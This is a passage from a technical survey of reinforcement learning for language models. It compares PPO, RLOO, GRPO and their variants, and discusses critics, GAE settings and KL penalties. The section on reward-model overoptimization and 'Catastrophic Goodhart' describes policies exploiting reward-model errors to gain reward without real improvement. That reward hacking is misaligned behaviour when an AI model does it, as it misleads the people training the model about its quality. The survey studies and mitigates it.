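Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Removing clipping, and then the probability ratio as well, did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly. This result depends on the training schedule, though. The runs took only two gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 for PPO on MuJoCo, and clipping could affect only the second step.

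Finally, Ahmadian and colleagues treated the whole response as a single action, instead of treating each token as one, because the reward model scores only the finished text. The method then reduces to the basic policy gradient, which Williams published in 1992 as REINFORCE, and the only remaining choice is the baseline.

### Baselines from other responses: RLOO and GRPO

The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. It takes no account of the prompt, so every response to an easy prompt looks good and every response to a hard one looks bad. A critic fixes this but is another large network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues, has the policy write $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

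$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $R$ includes the KL penalty. The baseline for each response leaves out that response's own reward, so it doesn't bias the gradient. In effect, this estimates the prompt's value afresh each time from responses sampled from the policy.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference text. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO that trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without using a reward model or generating new responses.

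| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversation (Pythia) | Conversation (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient by token, critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO performed best in every comparison. It keeps three networks in memory, compared with PPO's four, but has to generate several responses to each prompt. The third row is perhaps more informative, because REINFORCE, which has no critic, did slightly better than the token-level policy gradient.

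In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a similar method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and used it to train a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics. According to the paper, GRPO drops the critic because the critic takes substantial memory and computing, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one has a score.

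For each question, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\rho)\Big\}$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The first part is PPO's clipped objective, where $r_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$ and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term rather than part of the reward.

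Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is right:

| Response | Reward | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.433, and 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) In both methods the right answer gets three times the weight of each wrong one, with the opposite sign. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, which a baseline isn't supposed to do, but this only multiplies the RLOO advantage by 3/4.

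Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much each question counts. In a group of 64 answers with one right, the right answer's advantage is about 7.9 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. With 32 right, each right answer's advantage is 1 under GRPO and 0.51 under RLOO. Relative to RLOO, GRPO therefore gives the very hard question about four times as much weight as the one with half its answers right. It does the same for very easy questions. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, both methods give every answer an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

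GRPO also divides the loss for each response by the response's length, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage.

DeepSeek used 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and a trained reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so all the probability ratios were 1 and the clipping in the formula had no effect. The gains are over the same model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether training with a critic would have worked better or worse.

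### The case for well-tuned PPO

An obvious objection to Ahmadian and colleagues is that their PPO was weak. On the Llama conversations, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, while those from RLOO with four responses per prompt averaged 60.6. Responses as short as PPO's will lose most comparisons, and something had probably gone wrong in training.

The summarisation results also suggest that PPO could do much better than it did in *Back to Basics*. Huang and colleagues used the same dataset and the same 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, and their PPO won nearly 80% of comparisons. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO won 67.6%, and their best RLOO won 77.9%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges were different. Huang and colleagues also trained on a million summaries, at least three times as many as Ahmadian and colleagues did.

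*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with DPO on a 13-billion-weight model, using the same preference data for both. PPO had the higher average score over 11 benchmarks on all five datasets, by 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Better data mattered more than the algorithm. In *Back to Basics*, by contrast, DPO had beaten PPO by 10 and 30 points on conversation.

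*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows how DPO can go wrong in a small example with three possible responses, the third of which the reference model never produces. DPO can reach its lowest loss with a policy that gives this third response a probability of 90%. PPO can't learn this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for a response the reference model never produces.

These results support PPO over DPO more strongly than over RLOO. PPO, RLOO and GRPO all learn from responses generated by the current policy, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset. That difference may explain PPO's lead over DPO even if the critic and clipping contributed nothing. The studies also predate the use of long written reasoning, which places much heavier demands on critics.

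Meanwhile, most researchers working on reasoning moved to GRPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Neither reason is evidence that critics don't help, and researchers resumed testing critics in 2026.

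## Long reasoning and the trouble with value estimates, 2024–2025

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On hard problems it can run to tens of thousands of tokens, usually with a single reward at the end. PPO's critic and its usual GAE settings had worked for short replies but often failed on long reasoning. In response, some researchers dropped the critic and others repaired it.

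### How little of the final reward reaches early tokens

With a discount of 1, GAE multiplies the last token's residual, which contains the final reward, by $\lambda^n$ when it computes the advantage of a token $n$ positions earlier:

| Distance from the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 in 10^23 | 0.00004 | 1 |

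The simulated cheetah avoids this problem because it receives a reward at every step. At the usual robot settings, GAE mainly uses the rewards from about the next 17 steps, which show whether a push helped. In a 5,000-token solution, the next 20 tokens normally contain no reward, so the advantage of almost every token depends on the critic alone.

The critic's training has the same weakness. PPO code commonly trains the critic to match the GAE advantage plus the critic's current prediction. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this target consists mostly of the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens. Information about the reward at the end therefore takes many updates to reach earlier tokens, and errors in the critic's predictions spread backward in the same way.

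*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces the habit of setting λ to 0.95 in generalized advantage estimation to MuJoCo and Atari. Rewards accumulate over a run in those environments, which makes the return noisy enough that reducing the noise is worth some bias. By contrast, a single reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, however long the response is.

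### Critics that could barely rank partial solutions

Relying on the critic would matter less if its estimates were accurate. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested their accuracy on school and competition mathematics, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They tuned PPO carefully and settled on $\lambda = 1$, so the shrinking weights described above can't explain their results.

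The researchers measured the true value of a partial solution by having the model complete it 256 times and counting the correct answers. The critics scored well on a standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variation in true values. But when given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training.

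These results are compatible. Much of the variation in value probably comes from differences in problem difficulty, which a critic can learn without tracking the solution's progress, but advantages depend on much smaller differences between continuations of the same solution. The critic's errors also grew over the course of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

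VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh rollouts. It divides each solution into steps, usually a sentence or a line, and has the policy complete the solution nine times from the start of each step. The average reward of those completions is the estimated value at that point. A step's advantage is the change in estimated value from its start to its end, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The method is close to TRPO's vine scheme, which is easy to apply to text.

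In one example, the problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model should have found the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, but it tried to calculate $f(4)$ instead, and VinePPO gave that step an advantage of −0.6. GRPO would have penalised every token in the solution equally, including the correct first line.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. Each round of training took longer, but it needed far fewer rounds to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH, the competition problems:

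| Model | Seconds per round, PPO | Seconds per round, VinePPO | Reduction in rounds | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion weights | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 7 billion weights | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

This is good evidence that better value estimates help, because VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only how it estimated advantages. But the number of extra tokens it must generate rises steeply with solution length. A 1,000-token solution with 10 steps needs around 45,000 extra tokens, since each step requires nine completions that average 500 tokens. A 10,000-token solution with 100 steps needs about 4.5 million, since its completions average 5,000 tokens.

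### Why DeepSeek trained without a critic

DeepSeek used GRPO for R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning alone, and for its successor R1. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*, presents GRPO as a simpler form of PPO that uses fewer resources. An appendix to a later version repeats *DeepSeekMath*'s two reasons for avoiding a critic: it takes extra computing resources, and it has difficulty predicting a reward that comes only at the end. The appendix adds that long reasoning makes prediction even harder, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

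The difficulty of predicting how one attempt will end is a weaker argument against critics than it seems, because a critic only has to predict the average reward from a given point, which is easier. If the model is likely to discard its opening lines, the right prediction after those lines is roughly its usual success rate on the question, which GRPO's group average already estimates. A critic may therefore add little early in a response, but this doesn't show that it does harm.

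DeepSeek's own comparison also suggests that PPO's resource demands were the stronger reason for using GRPO. On MATH, with a model that uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek concluded that PPO could be competitive but needed more tuning and memory.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero: PPO with λ = 1

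Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, kept PPO and set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1. If $R$ is the final reward and every other reward is zero, each prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so GAE reduces to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T-1}\big(r_l + V(s_{l+1}) - V(s_l)\big) = R - V(s_t)$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and the value after the last token is zero. Suppose the critic's last three predictions are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the answer is correct. The residuals are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.5, or 1 − 0.5.

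The final reward now counts in full for every token. Unlike GRPO's baseline, the critic's prediction can change during the response. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the early tokens of a correct solution get an advantage of 0.5 and the last ones get 0.05.

In their tests, the training reward rose quickly and stayed stable with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 0.95$ it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. A discount below 1 shortened responses and limited final performance, as expected, because it makes a correct answer worth less the later it comes.

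Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that DeepSeek had also trained with the R1-Zero method. Their version outscored DeepSeek's by 48.1% to 47.0% on AIME 2024, 92.2% to 91.6% on 500 MATH problems, and 55.5% to 55.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions. These differences are small, and the two groups used different training questions.

Hu and colleagues also report needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's Qwen run, but the steps may not be comparable. Each of their steps used 8,192 responses, while each R1-Zero step used 512. If the Qwen run also used 512, Hu and colleagues trained on about 1.6 times as many responses in total. Still, their result shows that PPO can work on long reasoning without elaborate changes.

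### VC-PPO: a better start for the critic and two values of λ

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found another cause of failure. When they applied ordinary PPO to long reasoning, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. They traced this to initializing the critic as a copy of a reward model, a practice Stiennon and colleagues had introduced for summarization.

A reward model is trained to score only finished responses, and it tends to score partial responses lower the less complete they are. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as the response goes on, whether or not the reasoning is good. If the prediction rises by 0.001 with every token, GAE at $\lambda = 0.95$ overstates the advantage of most tokens by about 0.02. Yuan and colleagues measured a larger bias for earlier tokens, and argue that this pushes the policy towards short responses.

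Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy, using the actual final rewards as targets. With this pretraining, response lengths no longer collapsed. The number of pretraining steps also seemed to matter. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

VC-PPO also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic always uses 1, so it learns directly from the final reward. The policy can use a lower value to reduce noise. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, AIME accuracy was:

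| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 for both | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two methods scored almost the same on science questions and competitive programming, so VC-PPO's advantage was mostly in mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

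Yuan and colleagues argue that using a different $\lambda$ for the critic than for the policy adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation removes only the critic's prediction at the current token, which is an ordinary baseline. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic's later predictions still bias the gradient, as they do in robot control. The method works because pretraining the critic and setting its $\lambda$ to 1 make those errors smaller.

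The last row of the table seems to conflict with Open-Reasoner-Zero, where $\lambda = 1$ worked best. But Hu and colleagues compared it only with 0.95 and did not pretrain their critic. They also averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses, which would remove much of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ is meant to reduce. These differences may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested whether they do.

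### VAPO: matching λ to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda$ treats a 200-token answer and a 20,000-token answer alike. *VAPO* (2025), which came from an overlapping team at ByteDance a month later, makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of each response. The weights that GAE gives to successive residuals, $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly how many tokens ahead it looks. Setting this sum to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response gives

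$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about

$$\lambda^l = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\Big)^l \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-x)$ is close to $-x$ when $x$ is small. The logarithm of the weight is therefore about $l \times (-1/\alpha l) = -1/\alpha$, and the length cancels out. VAPO uses $\alpha = 0.05$:

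| Response length | λ | Tokens GAE looks ahead | Weight at the first token | Weight with λ fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 | 2 in 10^10 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 | 2 in 10^9 | 5 in 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 | 2 in 10^9 | 2 in 10^223 |

At this setting, the constant weight is still only about two in a billion, so the final reward has almost no direct effect on the first tokens of any response. However, GAE's horizon in a 10,000-token response grows from 20 tokens to 500. This probably helps by averaging out errors in the critic's individual predictions, and it gives the last few hundred tokens a substantial share of the real reward. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses a larger $\alpha$ of 0.4, which raises the first token's weight to about 0.08.

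VAPO combines seven changes to PPO. Its team trained Qwen2.5-32B and removed the changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for policy and critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
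| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several responses per question | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The seven losses add up to 123 points, although the total improvement over PPO is only 55, so the changes depend heavily on one another. The three largest losses come from removing changes to the critic or GAE. Three full runs each peaked at 60 or 61, so the final score was probably not luck.

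On the same model, DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no critic, had scored 50. VAPO's 10-point lead overstates the benefit of a critic, because VAPO also borrowed two of DAPO's improvements and added a term that trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Without that term, VAPO scored 54, ahead of DAPO by about one question out of 30. With a fixed $\lambda$, it scored 45, below DAPO.

### Two biases in GRPO

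The gradient can still be biased without a critic. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two sources of bias in GRPO: dividing by the length of each response and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing by length makes each token count for less in a longer response. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and it encourages short correct answers more per token than long ones.

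R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have caused part of the growth. They also found that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote self-corrections such as "wait" before any reinforcement learning.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a question, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result for large groups, which follows from

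$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Ignoring clipping, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a question, instead of average accuracy. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and nearly solved questions. The extra weight might be useful for hard questions, but it is difficult to justify for nearly solved ones, where there is almost nothing left to learn.

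Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. It replaces the response length with a constant divisor, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, which keeps the loss at a manageable size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that removing the length division alone makes the loss about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger.

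They compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Responses grew longer with both at first, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter while maintaining accuracy, so the gain is mainly in efficiency. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it doesn't show how much dividing by the standard deviation matters by itself. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to recheck a comparison between training on only correct answers and training on only incorrect ones, and found the same trends.

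Liu and colleagues also found the division that causes GRPO's length bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length, so dividing by length does no harm. Open-Reasoner-Zero's code was one of the five, so the growth in response length that Hu and colleagues reported may also come partly from this bias.

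## The penalty for moving away from the starting model, 2019–2026

GRPO's formula also includes the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues added to PPO in 2019. During 2025, many groups training reasoning models removed it, while others kept it with a very small weight.

### Two limits on KL divergence

TRPO and PPO restrain each update but not the total distance from the starting model, which the KL penalty discourages. Suppose a robot's policy draws a torque from a bell curve of fixed width, and each update moves the centre by 0.14 standard deviations. Each update then has a KL divergence of 0.01, the limit TRPO used. After 100 updates in the same direction, the centre is 14 standard deviations from where it began. KL divergence grows with the square of this distance, so the divergence from the starting policy is about 100 nats.

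Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, without a penalty, a language model's divergence from its initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO's limit on each update slowed this growth but did not stop it.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big]$$

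where $\rho$ is the reference model. Since $r$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, fixes that and gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

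The policy can't change $Z$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference |
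|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds as in the reference model, so the penalty preserves variety among equally rewarded answers. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero probability.

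The values of $\beta$ used in practice put this optimum very far from the starting model. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10^21. Training probably stops long before reaching the optimum, so the final model depends on when training stops as well as on $\beta$.

The formula has the same form as Bayesian inference, which multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The mathematics was already familiar from research that treats control as inference, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes alongside a short proof.

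Korbak and colleagues used this Bayesian reading to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the policy has tried every possible text. They also point out that some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, while reinforcement learning without the penalty produces degenerate text. But they acknowledge that a user who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the single best one. Similarly, concentrating on one correct solution to a mathematics problem does less harm than concentrating on one reply in conversation. The Bayesian view also gives little guidance on how to choose $\beta$.

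### Does the penalty prevent exploitation of the reward model?

Gao and colleagues measured how training against an imperfect reward model affects a policy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then trained the policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

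The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their peaks were higher and came later. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

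Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they added it, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, which they compared to ending training early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Later experiments were more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a reward model to train Qwen models to follow instructions. They tuned the penalty and stopped each run early. Adding the penalty raised the rate at which models beat reference responses from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. The penalty evidently helped beyond what early stopping achieved alone, although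 GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements.

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

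How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the problem as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws from a bell curve. In this model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

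They tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so the 2.3 nats may not apply directly to reinforcement learning.

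### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one response in 10^18 scores above a million. A policy that writes such responses once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.0003 nats. If the high scores are errors, the policy gets a large reward with almost no penalty but is no more useful than before.

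If the chance is $e^{-t}$ instead, gaining 10 points this way moves the model about 10 nats from the starting model, no matter how extreme the responses are. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then earn very high reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. The two reward models the paper examined looked light-tailed. It also searched directly for token sequences that one of them overrated. A policy that wrote the best sequence from that search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting model but gain less than 0.03 points of average reward.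 The heavy-tailed failure is therefore probably not a problem for reward models like these. The paper also proved that the penalty can work when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but this guarantee may not apply either, because errors in real reward models are unlikely to be independent of quality.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training software estimates the KL divergence from the tokens the policy actually wrote. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. If $u=\rho/\pi$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

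$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

The average of $k_1$ is exactly the KL divergence, but single values are noisy, and they are negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability. $k_2$ is never negative but has the wrong average. $k_3$ adds $u-1$ to $k_1$. This keeps the average correct, because $u$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples, and it makes every value zero or positive, because $u-1$ is never smaller than $\ln u$.

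Schulman tested three estimators of the KL divergence, $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$, on two pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. The average of $k_2$ was off by only 0.2%, but this error rose to 25% when the true divergence was 0.5. Because $k_3$ is unbiased, it is the best of the three on this evidence, and GRPO uses it.

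### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and a good estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a good gradient. The gradient has two parts, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given text and how often that text comes up:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\ln\pi]$$

PPO for language models subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, so it produces only the second part. GRPO produces only the first part because it puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it.

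In a two-action example, the policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the reference model chooses each 50% of the time. As before, increasing the single weight $\theta$ raises the probability of A. The true KL divergence is 0.368 and its gradient is 0.198, so a correct penalty lowers $\theta$.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
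|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | **0.198** | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.101 | **0.198** |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Each of the three KL estimators can go in the reward or in the loss, but only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss give the correct expected gradient. $k_2$ does so even though it is a biased estimate of the KL divergence itself. The gradient of $k_1$ in the loss averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. $k_3$ in the reward can push the policy further away from the reference model.

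Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, identified these errors in the loss and pointed to GRPO's published pseudocode and several open-source projects. They showed that using $k_3$ in the loss minimises the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$. This still pulls the policy towards the reference model but leads to a different optimum. In the three-answer example with $\beta=0.1$, the policy would settle at about 3%, 3% and 94%, rather than at 99.99% for C.

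They found a second error in losses that add up a separate penalty for each token. These losses ignore an early token's effect on later ones, even though it can lead the model into a passage where it differs greatly from the reference model.

The errors made little difference when the policy stayed close to the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, using $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at each KL divergence as using the correct gradient for each token. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, a task in which the divergence starts high. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using $k_3$ in the loss made little progress.

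Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places, mainly on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

- **$k_1$ in the reward:** stable, with the best scores.
- **$k_3$ in the loss:** stable, with lower scores.
- **$k_1$ in the loss:** unstable in several runs.
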